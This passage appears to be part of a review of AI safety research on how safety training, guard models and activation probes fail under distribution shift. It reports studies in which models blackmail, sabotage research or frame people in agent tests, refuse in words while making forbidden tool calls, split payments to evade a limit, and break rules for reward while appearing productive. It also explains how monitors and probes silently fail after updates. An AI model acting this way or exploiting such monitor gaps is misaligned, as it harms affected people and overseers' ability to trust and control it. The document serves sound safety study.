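They now largely blame the gap between training and use. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat without tools. That had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chat. On this account, the model treated the test prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in science fiction might. This fits well with a test about sabotaging cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Its good behaviour had become partly tied to the name, much as the warehouse robot's caution was tied to orange vests.

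Kutasov and colleagues give further evidence from three kinds of experiment. They trained a base model (one with no chat training) on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of fiction about AIs that behave well, then gave it the same generic chat training as a comparison model. Misconduct fell significantly, although the stories were not about blackmail. Better examples in the safety training also reduced misconduct. Finally, reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour improved a smaller model's conduct, even in a version that had not been trained on any of the new material.

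The reinforcement-learning result is evidence against accidental rewards as the cause, since they should have made the model worse. It is weaker evidence against a side effect of skills training, because this run used only the tasks that target harmlessness. The results from the stories and the better examples don't identify the cause either, because a fix can work whatever caused the problem. The gap therefore explains all the results, but skills training may have contributed.

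### Training on the test and training on something else

To fix this, Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on situations like those in the test. They generated about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, and kept only those in which it behaved well. This helped surprisingly little. They then got the responses to include the reasons for the AI's behavior by adding an instruction to think about ethics and transparency when generating the transcripts. They removed the instruction before training, so the model trained on only the resulting answers.

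| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, with good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with good conduct and reasons for it | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The rates are averages over three tests in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic had finished pretraining the model before it published the tests, so the model could not have been trained on descriptions of them.

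The last row is the most interesting for transfer because 3 million tokens of advice data worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the agent tests. In the advice data, a user has the dilemma and the AI only talks about it, with no tools and nothing at stake for itself. A discriminator could tell these conversations from the agent tests almost perfectly, so a divergence bound would give no useful guarantee of transfer.

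Choosing advice as the topic of the training data was not enough by itself. In the last step of data preparation, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from the reasons for good conduct than from examples of it. This is plausible, because a transcript in which an AI carries on with its work is compatible with many explanations, including that the AI did not notice the chance to misbehave.

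Claude Sonnet 4.5 is one of only two released models that Anthropic trained on near-copies of the blackmail test. It scored close to zero on the test, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models, which came later. The test had been useful because it stood for a broad class of unfamiliar situations. Once Anthropic had trained on near-copies of it, a good score was evidence only about situations like those in the test.

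Released models differ in many ways, so this comparison alone would not show that the near-copies were to blame. A more controlled comparison, between experimental versions of Sonnet 4, supports that explanation. Kutasov and colleagues tested these versions with an older form of their automated assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. The version trained on 3 million tokens of advice did better overall than those trained on 30 or 85 million tokens of near-copies.

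Two other repairs, training on documents about the constitution and on positive stories, also used material unlike the tests. Together they cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. These figures aren't comparable with the table because they come from one test, on models that had received only light chat training.

The other repair changed the safety tasks. Kutasov and colleagues took chat tasks containing a harmful request and, without changing the request, added more varied system prompts (the operator's standing instructions) and descriptions of tools irrelevant to the task. Scores on the agent tests then improved faster during training. The gain was small, and because they changed the prompts and the tools together, it isn't clear which mattered. But if descriptions of irrelevant tools can help, some of the original failure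 may have come from how the input looked rather than from any decision about tools.

Anthropic used these methods for every model from Opus 4.5 onwards. Opus 4.5 scored zero on the agent tests, but Kutasov and colleagues say the score reflects their current tests and does not guarantee safe behaviour elsewhere.

### Refusing in words and making the call

Chat evaluations usually check whether the model's text contains a refusal, which can be the wrong thing to check for an agent. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) compared what models wrote with what they did in the same run. They gave six models mock tools in six regulated fields, including medicine, finance and law, and asked for things the field's rules forbid, mostly access to personal or confidential data. They used three system prompts: one neutral, one with an added warning to check authorisation before any call, and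 one encouraging the model to use its tools freely. Half the requests named the tool, and half described only the goal. The study produced 17,420 usable runs, including repetitions and harmless control requests.

A case counts as a gap when the model refuses in its final message and includes no personal data there, but has attempted at least one forbidden call. Fixed rules determine which calls are forbidden, so no other model has to judge the calls.

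| Model | No forbidden call, neutral prompt | No forbidden call, safety prompt | No forbidden call, tool-encouraging prompt | Gap, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 4% |

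Even with the safety prompt there were 219 gaps, about 5 per cent of the runs with forbidden requests. The share of refusals that came with a forbidden call is more useful to an operator who relies on refusals as a signal. Under the tool-encouraging prompt, that share was 79.3 per cent for GPT-5.2 (211 of 266 refusals), so a dashboard that counted refusals would have shown it declining requests it had already acted on. Claude's share under the same prompt was 7.2 per cent. With the safety prompt, the shares ranged from 1.0 per cent for Claude to 31.3 per cent for DeepSeek.

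The headline rates are hard to interpret because they partly reflect how often the models used tools at all. Claude made no tool calls in 74 per cent of runs under the neutral prompt, which explains much of its lead. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24 per cent of the time. DeepSeek's odd improvement when the prompt encouraged tool use came from making fewer calls of every kind.

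The scoring checks for a refusal in the message after the last tool call. It therefore counts a gap both when a model announces a refusal while exporting the data and when it queries the records, sees what they contain and then declines to pass them on. Cartagena and Teixeira reply that the query itself is the violation, which is fair for an export but less convincing when a model first looks at a database without knowing what it contains. The tools were also mock-ups that returned everything to anyone, and most of the requests used adversarial wording, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

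In some runs, software blocked the forbidden calls. Under the neutral prompt, this reduced leaks of personal data into the model's replies by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model, but did not measurably reduce attempts to make the calls. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of at least 10 to 13 points. Blocking calls therefore limits the damage without making the model itself safer, and an operator who counts only completed violations won't see how often the model attempts them.

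Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models choose words and tool calls through partly separate internal processes, and that safety training has mostly shaped the choice of words. They call this a hypothesis, and they did not look inside the models. They also didn't run the same requests without tools, so their experiment can't show how much having tools changed the models' behavior.

### One payment rule with and without tools

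*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compares chat with tool use in two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. The models worked for a simulated bank that limited each transfer to 1,000 dollars and banned splitting payments to get around the limit. Each model received 50 requests of each of five kinds, once as a chatbot without tools, once with a transfer tool that let violations through, and once with a tool that blocked them, for a total of 1,500 runs. The rates below combine attempted and completed violations.

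| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 with tools | Mistral 7B with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63% | 0% |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Arithmetic needed first | 82% | 57% |
| Apparent order from an administrator | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

In one example, the model was asked to move 2,000 dollars as an internal correction. As a chatbot, it refused and cited the limit, but when it had a working tool, it made two transfers of 1,000 dollars each.

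The two conditions in this contrast measure different things. A chatbot without tools cannot make a transfer, so its rate of forbidden transfers is zero by design. The only fair comparison is between forbidden transfers with tools and bad advice in text. Llama gave no bad advice, so for that model the difference is large. Yu and colleagues describe both models in their abstract as perfectly compliant in text, but their results show Mistral breaking the policy in words in 18 per cent of the arithmetic requests and 18 per cent of the emergencies, the latter being the same rate as with tools.

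The paper also argues that blocking hides a model's intentions, because Llama attempted violations in 82 per cent of the arithmetic runs but completed them in only 41 per cent. The gap may simply reflect how the 100 runs with tools were divided, with blocking in 50 and no blocking in the other 50. If Llama tried to break the rule in 41 runs of each kind, then 82 runs contain an attempt, but only 41 contain a completed violation because blocking stopped the rest. In that case, the lower completion rate is a result of blocking half the runs and adds nothing to what the attempt rate shows about Llama. The broader point that operators should log attempts as well as outcomes still holds.

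The experiment tested only two old models and one banking rule, so it is limited evidence about language models in general. It does show that a model can state a limit correctly in chat and then exceed it when using a tool.

### Dangers that the request does not mention

All these tests made the rule or the temptation explicit. Often, though, nobody mentions the danger, and the model has to recognise it from what it already knows. A parent might ask what else to pack with melon balls for a 10-month-old's lunch, without knowing that melon balls are a choking hazard. *SAGE-Eval* (Yueh-Han, Davidson and Lake, 2025) turned 104 safety facts from reputable organisations into 10,428 naive questions of this kind, across seven areas such as medicine and outdoor activities. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed on only 58 per cent of the facts. More capable models, and models trained with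 more computing power, did only slightly better.

Those models are now old, so the 58 per cent figure should not be applied to current ones. The weak correlation with capability is more relevant here, because it suggests that a model can know a fact and still fail to apply it unprompted. *SAGE-Eval* tests this only in chat, the format that safety training covers best.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tests current models on the same hazards in chat and in action. Its eleven laboratory and household tasks each pair an innocent instruction with a hazard in the scene. For instance, the robot has to put away a knife, and the only free surface is a child's toy box. Each task comes in six settings. In the first, a user asks in chat what an imagined robot should do. In the second, the model is told that it is the robot, and in the third it gets a picture instead of a description. In the fourth, it writes a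 whole plan of robot commands, and in the fifth it issues commands one at a time with text feedback. In the sixth, it controls a simulated robot arm through camera images. Every setting includes the information that reveals the hazard. Six models completed 11,480 runs, including runs on control tasks.

Averaged over the models, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14 per cent in chat to 47 per cent with the simulated arm, but only the three models with public weights showed a measurable increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 2 to 80 per cent, Kimi K3 from 12 to 80 per cent and Qwen3.8-27B from 42 to 90 per cent. Among the three closed models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at or below 10 per cent in every setting, and Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11 and 31 per cent with no trend. DeepSeek looked as safe as the GPT models in chat, so a buyer who compared them only on chat tests would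 have had no warning of its higher rate with the arm.

In 73 per cent of unsafe runs, the model pointed out the hazard before going ahead, so ignorance of the hazard was not the usual cause. In one run, DeepSeek reasoned that pouring bleach into acid would release chlorine gas, decided to pour and mention the hazard afterwards, and did so. An operator who read the reasoning could have stopped it, but this would not have worked in every run, because in 32 per cent of the unsafe runs with step-by-step control the model never mentioned the hazard.

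When a model declined, Alt also had a simulated operator insist up to three times, without giving any new information about the hazard. Models that had declined then complied 10 per cent of the time in chat and 22 per cent of the time when controlling the robot step by step. Claude Fable 5.2 carried out the original instruction in only 2 of 220 step-by-step runs, but complied in another 54 after the operator insisted. The GPT models never complied after declining, though they also left 20 to 28 per cent of the harmless step-by-step tasks unfinished, compared with 9 to 12 per cent for the other four models.

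There are only eleven tasks, and the scoring differs between settings. Another language model judged the chat answers, while the simulator recorded what the arm did. A human check agreed with the judge on 48 of 50 answers, but the judge had called only three of those unsafe, so the check is weak evidence that its unsafe verdicts are reliable. The wording of one text description also misled most models about whether a mug was real or a picture on a screen. These problems don't seem large enough to explain a rise from 2 to 80 per cent, and the overall increase stays between 31 and 36 points when any one task is left out.

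Alt's tentative explanation is that safety training covers conversations far better than control loops, and that the closed models' developers have trained more broadly. This agrees with Anthropic's account of Claude 4. But the experiment treats the models as black boxes, and the closed models may differ from the open ones in many other ways.

### Guard models that read agent logs

Guard models can have the same gap, because most of them learned from single requests and replies. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tested them on ATBench, a set of 500 agent trajectories, which are full records of an agent's actions and their results. The trajectories average about nine turns, and half are unsafe. The unsafe step can come at any point, even if the final reply is harmless.

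| Guard model | Unsafe trajectories caught | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.8% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 16.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3Guard | 10.8% | 100% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.2% | 80% |
| PolyGuard | 87.6% | 68.7% |
| AgentDoG, trained on trajectories | 95.6% | 90.5% |

Llama Guard 3 caught 17 of the 250 unsafe trajectories. Every alarm it raised was correct, so an operator who reviewed only the alarms would have found no mistakes. To find any of the 233 it missed, the operator would have had to sample the trajectories it passed. PolyGuard caught most of the unsafe trajectories but raised many false alarms.

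The laboratory's researchers suggest distribution shift as a likely reason for the misses. Part of it is concept shift, because the task changed. These guards learned to judge whether a request or a final reply is safe, but on ATBench they must judge whether anything unsafe happened along the way. AgentDoG also had an advantage on this test, since the same method produced its training data and the test, although with different tools. On R-Judge, which others made, AgentDoG still caught 98 per cent of unsafe records, against 46.4 per cent for Llama Guard 3 and 5.5 per cent for Qwen3Guard.

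A guard's confidence scores don't reliably identify the cases it misses. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports calibration error, the average gap between a guard's confidence and its accuracy. For the smallest Qwen3Guard model, the error was 2 to 9 percentage points on ordinary requests and replies, but 49 points on ATBench. A system that sends only low-confidence cases to human reviewers would therefore fail to send them many of the cases they most need to see.

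To fix this, they rewrote each of 1,000 cases as a request, a reply, a conversation, an agent's log and a log of several agents working together, and trained the guard on all five versions. Training rewarded the model for classifying each version correctly, for representing versions of the same case similarly, and for being no more confident than its average success across the versions justified. The guard's F1 score on ATBench rose from 9.8 to 66.4 out of 100, and its calibration error fell from 49 to 8 points. Without the part of training that aligns the versions, the F1 score reached only 42.6. Fine-tuning can damage a guard model, but scores on ordinary requests and replies changed by about one point at most.

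The training data already contained agent logs, though in another format, so this is better described as filling the gap than as transfer across it. The logs were all synthetic, and Pham and colleagues do not claim robustness to new domains or tools. The absolute scores seem to depend on how each team ran the test. AgentDoG's 4-billion-parameter model scored 93.0 in its developers' evaluation and 71.1 in this one.

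### Safety training that did transfer

The advice data at Anthropic showed that safety training can work far from where it took place. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, tested this with the naive questions from *SAGE-Eval*, training three small models on facts from some subject areas and testing them on others. Their method uses two copies of a model. The teacher sees the question together with the relevant safety fact, and the student sees the question alone. The student writes an answer, and for each token *y*ₜ in it the method computes

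$$\delta_t=\log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid \text{question},\,y_{<t})-\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid \text{fact},\,\text{question},\,y_{<t}),$$

where π is the probability that each copy gives to that token after the ones before it, written *y*₍<ₜ₎. A token that the student finds likely and the reminded teacher finds unlikely gets a high δ. Training reduces the average, so the student comes to answer as if someone had reminded it.

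In the new subject areas, this method beat ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers for two of the models and matched it for the third. Because the student trains on its own answers, the training corrects mistakes it makes, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can lead it to copy the wording of the examples. However, Llama 3.1 8B's score on harmless questions fell from 0.89 to 0.81 out of 1 because it became too cautious about a few facts. The method also cannot teach a fact the model hasn't already learned. Han and colleagues note that it works only if a reminder already makes the teacher behave well.

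The strongest evidence of transfer between tool-using tasks comes from Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*. Shen built tasks in which an agent can finish its work within the rules but earns more by breaking them. In one, it completes computing jobs and may make only a limited number of external requests, but nothing stops it from making more. Shen trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the reward alone. A second copy lost a fixed amount λ if it broke a rule at any point in the run. In principle, following the rules becomes the best strategy as soon as

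$$\lambda>\text{best reward with a violation}-\text{best reward without one}.$$

If extra requests raise the best possible reward from 0.7 to 1.0, for example, any penalty above 0.3 is enough.

On tasks of this kind, the untrained model broke the limit in 27.1 per cent of runs, compared with 75.0 per cent for the copy trained on reward alone and 8.3 per cent for the copy trained with the penalty. The copy trained on reward alone also did more real work, so its operators would have seen only progress. Even when tasks with such a conflict made up only a quarter of the training, the model ended up breaking the rules for profit in 97.9 per cent of test runs on the external-request task. This is direct evidence that training for skill alone can make an agent less safe, the explanation that Anthropic's experiments left partly open for Claude 4.

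Shen then tested both copies on tasks they had not trained on. In these tasks, the agent prepares something for release, and the owner changes the rules for evidence or approval after the agent has passed a check. To stay within the rules, the agent has to notice that its old report or approval no longer counts. On 32 new tasks with two runs each, the copy with the penalty finished safely in 89.1 per cent of runs and the other copy in 53.1 per cent. Both completed all the work in every run, so no one could have told them apart by their output. When Shen combined the changing evidence rules with limits on the use of an outside vendor, the penalty's advantage shrank to 10.9 percentage points.

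Transfer also worked in the other direction, though less well. Shen trained two more copies on repairing software and reporting the results honestly, then tested them on allocating limited resources. The copy with the penalty broke the rules for profit in 17 of 62 runs (27.4 per cent), compared with 28 (45.2 per cent) for the copy without it. When the instructions permitted more resources, the copy with the penalty also did more useful work than the other copy.

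The penalty may have worked on the new tasks partly because they share a structure with the old ones. In both, the instructions state a limit and the tools allow the agent to exceed it, so it helps to check what is permitted before acting. This habit would help less if the agent had to infer the limit for itself, as in Alt's kitchen and laboratory. The comparison also somewhat overstates how much safe behaviour the penalty taught, because the other copy had learned to break rules during its own training. Part of the difference on new tasks may come from the penalty preventing that rule-breaking from being learned.

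## Safety components that fail when the model is updated

Unlike Shen's training, which changed the agent itself, other safety priors are separate components that depend on a model's internals, and they can fail when developers update the model but not the component. A probe is a small classifier, usually a logistic regression, that uses a language model's activations, the internal numbers that make up its embeddings, to estimate, for example, whether a request is harmful. Probes cost far less to run than a second language model, and some user-facing versions of Google's Gemini use them against misuse, as Shire and Kim (2026) note in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*.

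After an update, the same request produces different activations. This is covariate shift for the probe, but a monitor that checks the text of requests will not detect it because the requests have not changed.

Operators who run the model themselves have two advantages here that the warehouse lacked. They usually know when the shift happened, and their old labels are still correct, because whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on which model reads it. They can run their old labelled requests through the updated model and measure the probe's new error directly. (This doesn't work for a probe that predicts what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse, because the update can change the right answer.)

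### A simulated update

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect toxic comments from the embeddings of two small Qwen models, scaled each embedding to length 1, and then disturbed the embeddings to imitate a model update. The classifiers' ROC-AUC, the same area-under-the-curve measure used for the sepsis alarm, fell from 85 to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Their mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and they made 72 per cent of their errors with confidence above 0.8. Sahoo and colleagues say that rotating the embeddings by only about 1 degree was enough to cause this, and conclude that developers must retrain such classifiers at every update.

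The angle is wrong by a factor of almost thirty. The disturbance added independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates, so the noise as a whole has a length of about

$$0.02\times\sqrt{896}\approx 0.60 .$$

Random noise in so many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the embedding, so it rotates a vector of length 1 by about arctan 0.60, or 31 degrees. The figure of 1 degree would be right if the whole noise vector had length 0.02. The study's results suggest that a 1-degree rotation would do little harm, since ROC-AUC fell by less than 5 per cent with noise of up to 0.01 per coordinate, which rotates an embedding by as much as 17 degrees.

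Another of the simulated updates adds the same vector σ*v* to every embedding. A linear classifier with weights *w* and offset *b* then gives the score

$$w\cdot(z+\sigma v)+b=(w\cdot z+b)+\sigma\,w\cdot v .$$

The last term is the same for every comment, so the ranking doesn't change and neither does ROC-AUC. Rescaling the embeddings to length 1 afterwards makes only a slight difference, because with σ = 0.02 and a random *v* the scaling factors typically differ by less than 0.1%. Sahoo and colleagues nevertheless report a collapse to near chance for this kind of drift as well, so their code probably didn't match their equations.

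Their theoretical explanation doesn't predict a collapse either. They calculate a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79 and consider anything below about 3 unreliable. But this is a ratio of squared quantities, so a typical score is still √2.79 ≈ 1.67 standard deviations of noise from the decision boundary, and noise would push it across less than 5 per cent of the time.

They also report that toxic and harmless comments are about 20 per cent harder to separate in an instruction-tuned model than in a base model. The base model had 0.6 billion parameters and the tuned one 4 billion, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning. They didn't test a real update, and they list the size of the drift in real updates as an open question.

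The point about confidence still holds. A logistic regression's confidence depends only on how far the score is from the decision boundary, so a disturbance that pushes an input far onto the wrong side can produce a confident wrong answer. In the simulation, answers with a reported confidence of 90 per cent were right only 56 per cent of the time. The failure would have gone unnoticed only by someone who looked at answers one by one, because mean confidence fell by 0.12, a drop that can be distinguished from chance with about a hundred inputs from before the update and a hundred from after it.

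### What real updates do to probes

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model made by distillation (here, fine-tuning on text written by a stronger model). The test prompts included harmless ones with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

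The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' ROC-AUC changed by only −1.1 to +2.7 percentage points. In a preliminary run, distillation had turned the activations for individual prompts by roughly 16 to 38 degrees, about as much as the simulated noise. Unlike the noise, a real update moves related prompts in related ways. A probe's score changes only when activations move along its weight vector, and even then the probe can still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones if both move together. In all eight cases, new probes trained on the successors separated the prompts slightly better than the original probes had on the base models, which is further evidence against the idea that tuning makes harm harder to detect.

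Some updates do more damage. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested probes that were not retrained after the update, using two chat models and 2,520 combinations of model, update, layer, training sample and property to detect. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered the probes' ROC-AUC by 5 points or more in at most 3.3 per cent of cases. Fine-tuning with small trained add-ons did so in 43 to 54 per cent of cases and left 13.75 per cent of the probes with a ROC-AUC below 70 per cent, Duan's minimum for a usable probe. Large drops occurred in 57 per cent of cases for probes that detect personal information, and in 8 per cent for probes that separate harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them.

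The disagreement may come partly from which tokens the probes used. Duan's probes used only the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, while Tsatsos averaged over the last eight. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes for a text's authorship transferred well at the tokens of the text itself. At the final position, even probes trained on the updated model did worse than before in four of six model families.

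The information usually survived Duan's updates too. Retrained probes recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost ROC-AUC. Realignment takes less work than retraining and needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and gives the mapped activations to the old probe. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though Duan counted a case as repaired if it regained half its loss or rose above 70 per cent.

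Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, try to avoid having to repair probes after an update. They describe each input by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred fixed example inputs, which the new model processes once. If an update rotates all the activations together, these angles don't change. Probes trained on the angles worked better after updates than ordinary probes, and even worked on unrelated models, though less well. On one safety dataset, ROC-AUC was 94.9 per cent on the model a probe was trained on and 86.4 per cent on a different one. Transfer sometimes failed even though a new probe trained on the second model could detect the property easily.

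### The same ranking with the wrong threshold

ROC-AUC measures only how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, but a filter also needs a threshold. Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1 per cent of harmless prompts, then kept the probe and threshold fixed across 16 public model updates, two of which they also tested on a second dataset. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests. The largest rise, from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent, came when Mistral-7B went from base model to chat model, although ROC-AUC fell by only 0.6 points.

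Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1 per cent of them. If an update raises every prompt's score by 1.3, the ranking of prompts stays the same, but the threshold now flags 15 per cent of the harmless ones.

A downward shift in the probe's scores is more dangerous. On the next version of the Mistral chat model, the probe detected only 36.5 per cent of harmful prompts, down from 73.8 per cent, and its false alarm rate fell to about a twentieth of what it had been. Lowering every score by one standard deviation would have almost exactly this effect. ROC-AUC fell only from 97.8 to 97.3 per cent, so the probe would have passed a check of how well it ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. If 1 per cent of requests are harmful, the share of traffic flagged would drop from about 1.7 to 0.4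 per cent, which operators could easily mistake for good news.

Real updates also change the spread of the scores. A model that included both the shift and the change in spread matched the change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5 in 90 per cent of 63 tests, compared with 73 per cent for a model that included only the shift.

Operators can check a threshold with little effort by running their stored harmless prompts through the new model and counting how many now exceed it. Across many layers of the models, this check identified 94 per cent of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2 per cent for a rule based on ROC-AUC. It correctly cleared 89 per cent of the other cases. Choosing a new threshold using the same stored prompts brought false alarms back to within 2 per cent of their target in all nine tests of this repair.

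This doesn't restore detection, which ranged from 35 to 72 per cent after the repair, depending on the model and dataset. To measure detection, operators have to rescore harmful prompts as well. Realignment doesn't remove the need for a new threshold either. Shire and Kim found that one common way of fitting the map preserved the ranking, but the false-alarm rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases.

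### Guard models after harmless fine-tuning

Updating a model doesn't change how its guard model interprets a given request, because the guard reads text. But companies also fine-tune the guards themselves to adapt them to fields such as medicine or law. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (*When Safety Geometry Collapses*, 2026) fine-tuned three guards on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with answers. They then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and searched its output for keywords that indicate refusal or compliance, labeling anything else ambiguous.

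| Guard model | Refusals: original | Refusals: fine-tuned | Refusals: fine-tuned with repair | Ambiguous: original | Ambiguous: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% | 0% | 75% | 15% | 100% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 20% | 65% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5% | 15% | 25% | 90% | 75% |

The Llama Guard row casts doubt on the measure, because the unmodified guard refused one prompt in twenty and fine-tuning apparently improved it. Guard models are built to return a label, which a search for refusal phrases may miss. Even so, Granite Guardian's fall from 17 refusals to none is far too large to be chance.

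Hossain and colleagues say the guard fails because specialised guards represent harm in only a few internal directions, which fine-tuning then overwrites. Their measurements also fit a more mundane explanation, that the guard's last layer gave the same output for everything, perhaps because of a numerical fault in training. The distance between the guard's average internal states for harmful and harmless prompts fell from 12.19 to 0.00, and three other measures of its internal state also came out at 0.00. A guard that had only lost the ability to recognise harm should still represent different prompts differently. The test was also harsher than fine-tuning on a hospital's own labelled cases, because answering everyday instructions is a different task from labelling requests.

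The evidence for WildGuard is better. The attack success rate across four sets of attacks, as judged by Llama Guard 3, rose from 9.2 to 17.1 per cent after fine-tuning. General chat models show the same weakness. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that two versions of a Llama 3 model resisted every attack in a test. After they were fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, 60 per cent of attacks succeeded against one version and 86 per cent against the other.

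To prevent the damage, Hossain and colleagues add a penalty during fine-tuning. They first run a small set of harmful and harmless prompts through the original guard and find 32 directions in each of several layers that capture how the activations vary, with extra weight on the difference between the two groups. Training then minimises

$$\text{task loss}+\kappa\;\mathbb E_x\sum_{\ell}\Big\lVert F_\ell\odot U_\ell\big(h_\ell^{\text{new}}(x)-h_\ell^{\text{old}}(x)\big)\Big\rVert^2 ,$$

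where *h*_ℓ(*x*) is the activation in layer ℓ for prompt *x*, *U*_ℓ picks out the chosen directions and *F*_ℓ weights each of them. The strength κ rises when the penalty and the task pull the model in opposite directions.

With the penalty, Granite Guardian refused 15 of the 20 prompts, and the attack success rate for WildGuard fell to 3.6 per cent, below the original model's rate. The protection is limited by the prompts used to define the directions, and only 38 of the harmful ones were distinct. Physical-harm attacks on WildGuard succeeded 10 per cent of the time with the penalty and never without it, which Hossain and colleagues attribute to having too few physical-harm prompts.

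If a guard starts producing only ambiguous output, the software that reads it determines whether anyone notices. Software that lets a request through only when the guard returns "safe" will block everything, and users will complain within minutes. Software that blocks a request only when the guard returns "unsafe" will let everything through, and the log will look the same as if no unsafe requests had arrived. Hossain and colleagues warn that such outputs may pass unnoticed through later checks, but they didn't test a working pipeline. Counting the outputs that match no expected label would reveal this failure at once, but it would miss a guard that still returned expected labels and had become more lenient.

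### Updates confined to a certified region

A penalty only discourages harmful changes, and a strong enough reward for the new task can outweigh it. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, impose a hard limit instead, for reinforcement-learning policies that continue training on a second task. Their method has three steps:

1. List every state of the source task in which at least one action is unsafe, together with the safe actions there. This requires a rule that says which actions are unsafe, but not a full model of the dynamics.
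2. Find a large box around the policy's current parameters in which every possible policy chooses a safe action in every listed state. The box gives each parameter its own range.
3. Train on the new task, and after each update move any parameter that has left its range back to the nearest edge.

In the second step, the method has to check infinitely many policies at once. It does so with interval bound propagation, which passes ranges of numbers through the network instead of single values and so gives a worst case for the whole box. The quantity it bounds is the total probability that the policy gives to safe actions. If *M* actions are safe in a state, the policy's likeliest action is certain to be safe when

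$$\text{total probability of safe actions}>\frac{M}{M+1}.$$

For example, with three safe actions and one unsafe one, the combined probability of the safe actions must exceed 75 per cent. The most likely safe action then has a probability above 25 per cent, and the unsafe action has a probability below 25 per cent. This gives the theorem that if the policy always takes its most likely action, no update inside the box can make it choose an unsafe action in the source task.

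Anisimov and colleagues tested this on Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes in the ice, and moved the holes for the second task. They compared SafeAdapt with unrestricted training and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a common method that penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for the old task. They averaged the results over ten repetitions.

| Training on the second lake | Critical states with a safe choice, first lake | Runs without a fall, first lake | Runs that reach the goal, second lake |
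|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

SafeAdapt maintained its safety guarantee on the first lake without reducing performance on the second, although on larger lakes its performance on the new task dropped slightly. After unrestricted training, the policy still chose safely in 88 per cent of the critical states, but its unsafe choices in the rest were enough to make it fall into a hole in nine runs out of ten.

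The certificate covers safety only in the source task, because the list of unsafe actions describes the first lake and the holes are in different places on the second. The untrained policy in the first row lies at the centre of the certified box, and it never reached the goal on the second lake.

In a second game, the agent collects apples and should avoid poisoned ones. On the new layout, the original policy and the SafeAdapt policy both collected all the good apples, but the original policy scored exactly one point less, which is the penalty for a poisoned apple. Although the original policy was certified safe, it seems to have eaten a poisoned apple in every run on the new layout.

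SafeAdapt is therefore useful when an agent must stay safe at an old task after learning a new one, as with a robot that works at both warehouses. To certify that the robot is safe in the second warehouse too, someone would have to label the unsafe actions there, which is the knowledge that was missing. The method also needs a finite list of states, and its bounds become looser as networks get deeper, so it is far from covering an update to a large language model.
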